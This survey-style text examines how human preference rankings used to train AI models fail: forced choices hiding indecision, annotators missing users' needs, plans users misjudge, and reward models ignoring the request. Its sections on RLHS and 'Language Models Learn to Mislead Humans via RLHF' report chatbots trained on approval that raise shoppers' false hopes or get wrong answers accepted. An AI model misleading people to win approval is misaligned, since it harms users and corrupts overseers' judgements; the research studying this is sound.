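To tell all three situations apart, developers need to ask some annotators the same question twice, which separates the stable split from the other two, and let them decline to choose, which separates the first from the last.

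Even when 70% of annotators pick A, as many as 60% may have had no preference, since 40% could prefer A and the rest could split evenly. The right response depends on why annotators' choices differ. Averaging suits random variation, a stable split may require different outputs for different people, and missing preferences require another question. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a program that saw only forced choices did little better than chance at picking the right response.

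The analysis favors forced choice by assuming that people without a preference pick each output equally often. An "undecided" button would also be ambiguous, since annotators might press it for a tie, a refusal or incomparable options.

### What people do when they may decline

People who would rather not choose do not seem to pick evenly when someone makes them. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependants. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose. Everyone answered 15 questions:

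| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |

The group that could choose a coin flip did so for 30% of its answers. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patient 77% of the votes, and dropping the coin flips gives 89%. The group that had to choose a patient gave the more popular one 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of explaining the difference. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the group that had to choose gave the more popular patient about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips.

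One of their examples suggests why. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker. Most preferred to flip a coin when given that option. They apparently leaned towards one patient but did not think that a single drink should decide who got a kidney. A model trained on the forced answers would learn to choose the recipient based on that one drink.

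McElfresh and colleagues then tested explanations of indecision on a larger sample, with 40 comparisons per person. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the best explanation for 27% was that they declined to choose when the patients seemed too close in value, and for 21% it was that they declined when both patients seemed highly deserving. Nobody's answers were best explained by declining unless one patient was better on every feature. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) defines incomparability in much this last way, so the finding casts some doubt on that definition, though each fit used only 20 answers from a person.

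Flanigan and Si examined interviews from another study of kidney allocation and found signs of indecision in 18 of 20 participants. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs included hedging and self-correction, so some of these people may only have been thinking aloud.

### How many questions an "undecided" answer saves

To estimate the cost of forcing choices, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between candidates with five features. They ran each test with 40 random sets of weights on the features, and a learning program picked informative pairs and estimated the weights. When the simulated people were undecided but had to choose, they followed one of three habits:

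| Habit when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important feature that settles it | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the value at stake in the choices. Learning from forced answers therefore did almost no harm on average, but could lead to serious errors on particular choices. The estimated weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters if a developer wants to know what people care about as well as which option they would pick.

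Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report indifference and conflict. At a moderate level of indecision, the error in the weights, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people made only the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Allowing the extra answers therefore gave the same accuracy with at least 75 fewer questions. When the program discarded undecided answers, much as the InstructGPT researchers discarded ties, the error after 100 questions was 0.34.

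An undecided answer helps because it is quite specific. If someone can't choose between a patient with one more dependant and a patient who is ten years younger, the two differences probably matter about equally to her. If she picks the first patient, the extra dependant could matter slightly more to her or a hundred times more. A single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict.

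These savings may shrink with real annotators. The simulated people reported their indecision fairly accurately, whereas real people might claim to be undecided to avoid effort. The program also chose which pairs to compare and started with the five features that mattered. When indecision was most severe, the idealised forced choices worked better.

### How far ties and ratings repair the data

Developers can add ties to the Bradley–Terry model without much trouble. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version from 1967 with a parameter θ that controls how readily people call a tie:

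$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}$$

With θ at 1, this is the ordinary formula. With θ at 3 and A ahead by 1 point, people prefer A 48% of the time and B 11% of the time, and otherwise call a tie. If an interface forces them to choose and they split those ties evenly, the ordinary formula estimates A's lead as 0.77 points instead of 1. Liu and colleagues prove that ignoring ties always shrinks the estimated lead, and they find that models trained with ties did better. But language models supplied the ties in their tests, because datasets with ties from people were scarce. The proof also assumes that people split ties evenly, which the kidney experiment gives some reason to doubt.

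Many ties probably mean that two outputs are about equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that in votes from Chatbot Arena, the public site now called Arena, ties were more common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21% among the closest pairs. But a tie can have other causes. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) argues that a weak preference may show only that the difference was hard to spot, and proves that more comparisons of the same kind cannot generally distinguish a hard-to-spot difference from a small difference in value.

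Ratings of strength have similar limits. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same output again 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". Stronger preferences were therefore more stable, at least in this small group. But a strength rating doesn't show whether a slight preference comes from weak reasons or from strong reasons that nearly balance. The middle of a scale can also be ambiguous. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a method in which one label covers both outputs that seem about equal and cases where the annotator is unsure which is better.

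Drago and colleagues distinguish these cases by letting people answer A, B, indifferent or incomparable. The extra answers make training harder. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores, so it has no false low points where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that treats all four answers sensibly has this property when there are two or more objectives. Their method also requires the developer to know how many objectives there are.

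Wang doubts that ordinary annotators could use an "incomparable" button reliably, since telling incomparability from uncertainty takes some philosophical training. This may not matter much for estimating weights, because a single "undecided" button did well in simulation. The distinction matters more when the model has to act. If the head teacher is indifferent between two letters, the model can send either, but if she is torn between openness and privacy, it should probably ask her. A developer could run the small-improvement test by correcting one letter and asking the head teacher again, though she might still report a tie because she hadn't noticed the correction.

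### Comparing whole policies

None of these extra answers would show that the head teacher wants both groups in the newsletter. Someone comparing the autumn drafts can report that she is undecided, but that doesn't show that her answer depends on the spring issue.

Asking her to compare whole years could show it. Flanigan and Si also score decision rules, by adding up how strongly each priority favours one rule over another. With the weights used earlier, a mixed year has support of 0.90 and a year of two athletes has 0.05. On the autumn issue alone, the athlete has support of 0.05 and the musician has none. Comparing the two plans therefore reverses the conclusion a developer would draw from single issues. If all her priorities were perfectly separable, being undecided between two outputs would be the same as being undecided between two rules that differed only in that choice, and asking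 about the rules would add nothing.

This is harder on a larger scale. Twenty issues with two drafts each allow more than a million plans, and nobody can read everything a chat model might write. A developer could instead tell the head teacher what the other issue contains and ask about one draft at a time. This would work for a newsletter if the model could also see the list of past profiles when it chose the next one. It would not work for references that the model writes in separate conversations for different schools, because the model has no record of the other references.

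Annotators could compare batches of references instead. They could then check whether the model treats similar pupils alike, but only if a batch includes similar pupils, such as Amina and Adam, and they think to compare them. The developer still has to suspect the problem before choosing what to show. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities first, then using comparisons to learn the weights. The descriptions would help because a choice between batches, like a choice between single outputs, can fit several aims.

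## When the annotator is not the user, or cannot see the result

A ranking can mislead even when the annotator has a clear preference and the choice doesn't depend on other cases, because the annotator may not know what the user needs or how the output will turn out in practice. Suppose a man asks a chat model for a bread recipe for Sunday lunch and forgets to mention that one of his guests can't eat gluten. Recipe A is for a wheat loaf that takes an hour, and recipe B is for a rice-flour loaf that takes all morning. A hired annotator, not knowing about the guest, would probably pick A. The man would pick B if he remembered his guest, but he has never baked with rice flour, and neither he nor the annotator can tell from the recipe whether the loaf will hold together.

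### Judging on someone else's behalf

*UXBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants, lists misunderstood intent among the main causes of negative feedback. Annotators can misunderstand too, because requests often leave out something important. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 requests from five datasets used to test language models. It marked 76% as open-ended, 19% as matters of opinion and 18% as missing essential information, with some requests in more than one class. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the requests needed more context.

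Malaviya and colleagues then had language models invent the missing context as a list of follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has hypertension. When people were given this context, they agreed with each other about 3 to 5 percentage points more often, and AI evaluators agreed about 3 to 10 points more often. Evaluators with context also cited surface features such as style 5 to 7 points less often. For some pairs of AI models, adding context changed which model won overall.

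The gain for human annotators is modest, and context may not explain all of it. Before judging, annotators who received the context had to check each output against every item on the list, which might make anyone judge more carefully. The users were also imaginary, so the experiment shows that annotators agree more when they have the same user in mind, but it doesn't measure how often they would misjudge what a real user wants.

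Comparisons with the person concerned are less encouraging. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Emotions are not intentions, but an outsider has to infer both from text. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports that one outsider's rating of a user's satisfaction had a reliability of only 0.30, compared with 0.69 for the average of several outsiders. Averaging helps when outsiders make different mistakes but not when they all lack the same fact, so a hundred annotators would probably still choose the wheat loaf.

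*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, comes closest to the bread example. A simulated user who knew the full need rated the outputs, and two human annotators rated them after seeing the conversation and the final answer but not the original task. The annotators agreed more with an AI judge that also rated from outside than with the simulated user. But the simulated user's ratings better separated successful outputs from failed ones. The simulated user was a language model, so its advantage presumably came from knowing the need.

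### Guessing and asking

The model could ask the man whether any of his guests avoid certain foods. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that rankings discourage such questions. An annotator comparing a recipe with a question may prefer the recipe because it is a complete answer, even if the question would lead to a better recipe. The researchers offer this as an explanation for why models seldom ask, but did not test it on annotators.

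Their remedy is to have the annotator answer the clarifying question and read the resulting output before deciding which reply served him better. Suppose three people send the same bread request, and two want wheat bread while one needs it gluten-free. The wheat recipe satisfies two of the three. A question about diet, followed by the right recipe for each person, satisfies all three and ranks first. A question about oven size might still leave the model to guess about gluten and satisfy only two. The direct answer wins such ties, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

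Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on short factual questions with simulated users. Each simulated user wanted one of the answers that human annotators had given to the question. The scores below combine how many of a model's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| How the model replied | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
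| Asked first, after training on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asked first, with further training from a one-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asked first, with further training on the result of the next exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one exchange ahead clearly helped the models choose *which* question to ask. The table is weaker evidence about whether one-turn rankings favour guesses, because the models in the last three rows always asked. The one-turn reward model had also learned from general conversations, so some of the difference may come from training on this task. When Zhang and colleagues let the models decide whether to ask, the gains were smaller. Llama 2's decisions matched human judgements about which questions were ambiguous 54% of the time, compared with 52% for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising when it could already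 give the right answer.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in software tasks, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and a smaller share of them could get a useful answer.

Real users may also become less careful after a model asks them questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within one week.

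People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds on average reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted faulty responses unchanged 52% of the time, compared with 39%. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%, against 43% for faults elsewhere). Some of the extra trust was reasonable, since the responses they reviewed did match the preferences they had given, and they also accepted more of the correct ones. But they reported more satisfaction, so a developer who collected rankings at the end of such conversations might reward a model for faults that users had stopped looking for. Zhang and colleagues' simulated users avoid this problem because each one has a preferred answer from the start.

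### When users rank their own outputs

A developer can also avoid the annotator's guesswork by having users do the ranking, as ChatGPT sometimes does when it shows two answers side by side. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own requests but have little reason to choose carefully. A developer can test hired annotators with questions whose answers it knows, but it can't easily do this with users, who write their own requests.

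Cai and Li's solution is to take the two outputs from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users pick the stronger model's output with probability μ, then a user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, picks it with this probability:

$$P(\text{stronger model}) = \tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

With μ at 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and someone who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness, η, from their record and discards the labels of users who score low. The record alone can't determine η, because a 60% rate fits both full attention with μ at 0.6 and an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is the same for everyone and that the developer has estimated it separately, for example from experts' labels.

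This assumption could penalise users with unusual aims. Suppose the weaker model writes shorter recipes, and a careful user who reads recipes on his phone while cooking chooses the shorter one about half the time. His labels would look like random clicks, so the developer would discard them. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their requests into account when the assumption fails, which would help if the groups matched the differences in what people want.

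Careful people also change their minds. In the small repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer again only 68% of the time overall.

### The Planorama study

Users may know what they want and still misjudge which output will help them get it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Planorama, a website where 126 people answered 300 questions using step-by-step plans from language models. Each question had two plans. Half the questions were maths problems, and half were trivia questions that required several facts.

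In the main version, a user read both plans and picked the one she thought would help her answer more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. The website then gave her one of the two plans at random and showed it one step at a time. She had three minutes to find the answer, with a calculator for maths questions or a web search for trivia. Balepur and colleagues recorded whether her first answer was right and how long she took. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

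Nobody could try both plans on the same question, because she would know the answer after the first attempt. Different people therefore tested the two plans, and a good plan could look bad if weaker problem-solvers happened to get it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. In simplified form, the chance of a correct answer is:

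$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(\theta - \beta)\big)$$

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when using that plan, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. A second equation modeled the time taken to answer correctly in the same way. The plan counted as more helpful if it made the question easier than the other plan did, based on accuracy and speed combined.

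They then checked how often different signals picked the more helpful plan. A tie counted as half right, so guessing would score 50%:

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o preferred | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plans six reward models preferred | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

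Balepur and colleagues tested whether users disagree about plans because each knows what suits her. The website assigned plans at random, so the researchers could compare attempts where a user got the plan she had preferred with attempts where she got the other one. Accuracy and speed rarely differed, so personalising plans to each user's stated choices would probably have helped little.

Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. For trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated more words from the question; for maths, they preferred plans with less varied wording, perhaps because these looked more structured. These fairly simple features accounted for about 12% to 14% of the variation in preferences. They accounted for 5% of the variation in helpfulness for trivia, where shorter plans did help, and none for maths.

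For a trivia question about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton, one plan was to look for his "major films" and the other was to look for his "biggest box office hit". Most users preferred the second, but it led five users to search for that phrase and end up on an irrelevant page. Everyone who used the first plan answered correctly, compared with two-thirds of those who used the second. In a basketball problem, most users chose a plan with a familiar method, which worked 30% of the time, over an unfamiliar one that always worked. Checking the plans for mistakes would not have solved this, because the most common problem in 100 failed attempts by people and the GPT-4o agent was a correct step carried out badly.

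These were short tasks with known answers, and users had probably never tried to solve such questions from a plan before. Someone choosing between two letters to a landlord may have a better idea of what works. The score of 52% is also less damning than it looks because the labels for which plan was more helpful were noisy, with only 8 or 9 attempts per plan on average. Suppose one plan has a true success rate of 70% and the other 60%. With eight attempts each, the better plan would come out ahead only about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half, so even a user who always recognised the better plan would have an accuracy of about 66%.

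The comparison of preferred and other plans avoids this problem because it pools many attempts, but it would also show little difference if most pairs of plans were about equally good. Still, the study shows that users' choices were a poor guide to which plan would help with these questions, even though the researchers had asked them to choose the more helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues nevertheless worry that training only for helpfulness would be paternalistic. Someone might reasonably choose a slower plan that she enjoys more.

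### Ratings before and after the outcome

If people can't predict what will help them, a developer can ask them afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. A shopper scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs. If the product has that feature, her score is the price of the cheapest product with the feature divided by the price she paid, so the highest possible score is 1.

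Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest chatbot tells her so, and she buys nothing. A misleading one recommends a television and leaves her 90% sure that it is both suitable and the cheapest such model. If she thinks the only other possibility is that it is unsuitable, she expects this score when she rates the conversation:

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

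She expects 0 after the honest conversation, so she will rate the misleading one higher. Once the television arrives, she will know that the misleading conversation was worth −1 to her. Training on the ratings she gave before it arrived would teach the chatbot to raise her hopes.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people make bad purchases for the sake of training would be hard to justify. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate shoppers, their decisions and the outcomes. The simulated shoppers chose between conversations immediately or after learning the outcome. The chatbot could not improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating, because the outcome depended on the product's actual features.

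They tested two of the resulting chatbots on 200 people, who received a shopping requirement and decided whether to buy:

| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices made in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the chatbots almost equally, although one led to much worse decisions. This is strong evidence that later ratings can help when the result is clear and arrives soon.

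However, the later ratings were incomplete because people who didn't buy anything learned nothing more. If the chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase, that person would never find out and might remain satisfied. Liang and colleagues also note that consequences that unfold over many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar gap between approval and success. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 to judge each program. After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that was correct barely rose. In one of the story experiments, people accepted 65% of wrong answers,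 up from 41% before training. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In a 2026 conference paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the stories, so they could reward a convincing argument but not check it.

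In their ICLR Blogposts article, they describe rerunning one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text mattered a great deal. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people can be worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained, but not how often this happens when the training data contain the necessary information.

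### Trying an output before judging it

Some faults appear only when someone uses an output. A game's code may look fine even though the player falls through the floor. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents click through websites and games and gave AI judges a record of what happened. They tested the judges on 6,858 pairs of websites from Arena, whose users had spent at least a minute trying them.

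One judge predicted the users' votes 65.6% of the time from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot as well, and 69.1% with a record of the website in use. A second judge showed no clear improvement. When the judges had to say whether games met particular requirements, the record raised accuracy from 77.0% to 81.6%. But the games failed 323 of the 412 requirements, so if these are simple accuracy figures, a judge that always answered no would have scored 78%. The result was clearer for repairs. An AI agent that tried out its own repairs fixed 75.5% of the faults within five attempts, compared with 55.4% for one that only read the code.

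Chi and colleagues took many of the requirements from users' complaints. For example, a complaint about falling through platforms became the requirement that the player can stand on them. The user presumably already wanted this, but might never have thought to mention it if the game had worked.

### What better information would leave unsolved

Telling the annotator about the guest would settle the choice between wheat and rice flour, and a trial loaf would show whether the rice recipe works. Developers can often supply such missing facts, but they have more difficulty supplying the outcomes of both outputs in a pair. The man will bake only one loaf for Sunday, and Planorama's users could attempt each question only once, so only one outcome in each pair can be observed. A simulation can fill in the other, but its value depends on how well it predicts what would have happened.

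Outcomes also depend on luck. If the man's oven is faulty, a good recipe may produce a bad loaf, and ranking the recipe last would wrongly train the model to avoid it. Luck would average out over many attempts at the same recipe, but it may not for a decision that someone makes once, such as whether to accept a particular job.

Even with a complete record of outcomes, nobody can tell whether an output succeeded without knowing what counts as success. Balepur and colleagues defined a helpful plan as one that led to quick, correct answers, and Liang and colleagues told their participants which feature they needed. The man with the bread recipe has told nobody his aim. If he ranks the rice recipe first after lunch, his choice will still fit several aims, such as feeding his guest or learning to bake without gluten.

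## What models trained on rankings have learned

Suppose the man with the gluten-free guest ranks the rice-flour recipe first, and a developer trains a reward model on his choice. The model could learn that a recipe should suit the people who will eat it, or that rice-flour recipes deserve high scores whoever asks. Both lessons fit his ranking, but a model that had learned the second would score recipes wrongly for someone who wants a wheat loaf. Researchers can check for this by changing the request, keeping the outputs the same, and seeing whether the scores change.

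### Four outputs and four requests

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) ran this kind of test on 24 reward models, some of them ordinary language models prompted to judge outputs. They took requests from existing datasets and had language models write four outputs for each, differing in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then read all four and wrote a new request for each output, describing a situation in which that output would be the best choice.

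In one example, all four outputs explain armed robbery. One is a two-sentence formal definition, requested by someone preparing documents for a criminal case. Another is long and chatty, requested by someone who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. The full test has 1,097 sets like this, with 4,388 outputs and 13,164 requests, because each output's request has three wordings.

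A reward model that ignored the request would get exactly half the pairs right. For example, if it always scored the formal definition above the chatty one, it would be right for the lawyer and wrong for the workshop. If it had to pick one output out of four, it would be right a quarter of the time. Any result above these levels shows that the request affected the scores.

| Reward model | Picks the right output of two | Picks the right output of four |
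|---|---|---|
| Any model that ignores the request | 50% | 25% |
| Tülu 3, trained by direct preference optimisation | 55.38% | 31.07% |
| Tülu 3's separate reward model | 62.68% | 39.26% |
| Qwen3-235B, a language model prompted to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% |

The last two rows show the best results in the study. Picking one output of four is harder because the right output has to rank above three others, so some drop between the columns is expected.

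For any two outputs, a reward model can be right about both of their requests, one of them or neither. An accuracy of 70% therefore implies:

$$P(\text{both right}) - P(\text{neither right}) = 2 \times 0.70 - 1 = 0.40$$

So the best reward model changed its choice correctly for somewhere between 40% and 70% of the pairs of outputs. For the rest, it scored the wrong output higher for at least one of the two requests.

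The models' rankings also depended too much on how a request was worded. The Skywork model ranked the four outputs the same way for all three wordings of a request 58% of the time, and Qwen3-235B did so 16% of the time. But consistency means little without accuracy, because a model that ignored requests would score 100%.

These results show that the best reward models' scores depend partly on what a request asks for. They are weaker evidence about real users, because language models wrote both the outputs and the requests, and other language models checked them, though people inspected a fifth of the sets. The "right" output is therefore the one that a model wrote the request to fit, and a real lawyer might have wanted a reference to the statute. There is also no human score to compare with 70%.

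The aims in the test concern only style. Zhou and Li checked that the solutions to maths and coding problems were correct, so a reward model never had to choose between a pleasant output and an accurate one. The requests also reveal a good deal about the aims. The lawyer asks for a "precise, objective definition", whereas the man who wanted bread forgot to mention his guest.

### Easier tests and newer models

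Reward models do much better when three of the four outputs answer a slightly different question. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, included such a test alongside others on facts, maths, safety and precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Most of the requests came from real users. Guessing would score 25% on both tests in this table:

| Reward model | Avoids off-topic outputs | Follows precise instructions |
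|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2% | 42.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, its successor | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 96.4% | 50.0% |

The model in the last row did best on pairs in RMGAP. It nearly always picks the output that answers the question, but is much less reliable at picking which of several relevant outputs fits what the person asked for. The newer of the two Llama-based models scored 24 percentage points higher than its predecessor on precise instructions, but only about 3 points higher on RMGAP's pairs. The gain on precise instructions fits InstructGPT's earlier gains in following explicit instructions, but progress seems slower for aims that a user describes only indirectly.

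Some of what reward models have learned about requests probably does not come from rankings. Qwen3-235B nearly matched the best trained reward model in RMGAP without any training for that task, although its general training may have included preference data. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by freezing each model and training a simple classifier on its internal representation of an output. The classifier distinguished correct from incorrect outputs 72.6% of the time for GPM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 69.4% of the time for a Llama chat model of the same size that was not a reward model. The difference was larger for harmful and harmless outputs, at 90.9% against 80.4%. These figures probably overstate what affects a reward model's score, because a classifier can find information that the score doesn't use.

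A late-2026 experiment also found that reward models' scores contain useful information that comparisons could not have required them to learn. Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores for each request, and *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether the levels in reward models' scores are informative. It pooled 1,512 outputs to 378 requests and kept the 30% that each model scored highest. An annotator had rated each output for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The outputs selected by six reward models had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

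The researchers then subtracted an estimate of the average score for each request. This didn't change how outputs to the same request ranked against each other, but it lowered the average rating of the selected outputs by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had learned from pairwise preferences. Its scores therefore contained information about which requests had better outputs, perhaps left over from its earlier language training. That information helps with choosing training data, but it doesn't show that the model could identify which output suited a particular user.

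### Separating the request from the score

The usual training method does little to make a reward model use the request. A pair of outputs normally appears in the data with only one request, so training can lower the loss by raising the chosen output's score regardless of the request. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, replaced the requests in two datasets with others picked at random and scored the outputs again with a leading reward model. The gaps between the scores of chosen and rejected outputs stayed centred near their original values. Some of this is reasonable, since a careful output may be better than a careless one for many requests. But if the request is about tax, two explanations of armed robbery are both useless, and the gap between their scores should shrink.

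Mao and colleagues split the score of an output *y* to a request *x* into a part that depends on the request and a part that does not:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

Many splits would satisfy this equation. To choose one, they take two outputs and consider the requests that could have led to them, giving more weight to likelier ones. If Δ*r*(*x*) is the gap between the two full scores, the request-independent gap Δ*r*₂ is the number that makes the remaining preference even on average:

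$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2\big) = \tfrac12$$

Suppose the only possible requests are the lawyer's and the workshop leader's, and both are equally likely. A reward model scores the formal definition 3 points above the chatty explanation for the lawyer, and 1 point above it for the workshop. The request-independent gap is 2, because subtracting 2 leaves +1 for the lawyer and −1 for the workshop, and σ(1) and σ(−1) average one half. The reward model has learned the difference between the requests, but its general preference for formal text is stronger, so it still wrongly scores the formal definition higher for the workshop.

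To see how this happens, Mao and colleagues trained a small reward model on SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit. They copied half of the examples, added an instruction to each copy to make the output as long or as short as possible, and swapped the copy's labels where needed so that the output that obeyed was preferred. The part of the score that didn't depend on the request came to favour outputs that people had originally rejected, although a reward model that used the request could have learned from both versions. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, fell from 52.0% to 46.4%.

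To address this, Mao and colleagues postpone training on pairs where the part of the score that doesn't depend on the request already strongly favours the chosen output. This restored accuracy to 51.6% in the small experiment. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 300,000 ordinary comparisons, it raised accuracy from 72% to 82%. So reward models can learn more about requests from the same kind of rankings if developers train them differently. The method assumes that a score is the sum of its two parts, which Mao and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for every reward model.

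### Recovering the request from the output

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if an output does what the request intended, it should be possible to work out the request from the output. They trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the request from a numerical representation of the output, and treated a small error as a sign of a good match. They trained it on four outputs for each of 20,000 requests so that it would learn what the four had in common and disregard their quirks.

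In one test of the decoder, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each of 300 preferred outputs to be longer or more flattering without changing the facts. The decoder scored the original as a better match for the request than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. But when it compared the preferred output with the rejected output it was paired with in the dataset, it favoured the preferred one only 48.7% of the time, about chance.

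Lu and colleagues take the near-chance result as a sign that their measure adds something preference labels lack. It also suggests that the decoder mostly measures what an output is about. A right and a wrong solution to a maths problem are both about that problem, and the decoder favoured the right one only 47% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that annotators ignored what users wanted, because two outputs can be equally relevant to a request and still differ in how well they serve it.

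The same study found clearer faults in an ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters. When a longer and a shorter output had the same content, the model scored the shorter one higher only 24.6% of the time. When one of two long outputs drifted slightly off topic, the model scored the relevant one higher exactly half the time. Adding the decoder's measure to the training raised these figures to 48.0% and 64.2%. The ordinary model's result on relevance is far below the scores of over 96% on RewardBench 2, perhaps because the drift here was slight and this model was trained on only 70,000 comparisons.

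Following the request more closely lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.7% to 88.2%, because refusing a harmful request often matches what the user asked for less closely than answering it does. Developers who want a model to refuse some requests don't want a reward that always follows the user's intention.

### What the preference datasets contain

A reward model can only learn from differences that appear in its training data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven widely used preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data down into a small number of recurring features, to find the ways in which paired outputs differed, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each one changed an output's chance of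 winning when length was held constant. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the output | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, with criticism left out | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
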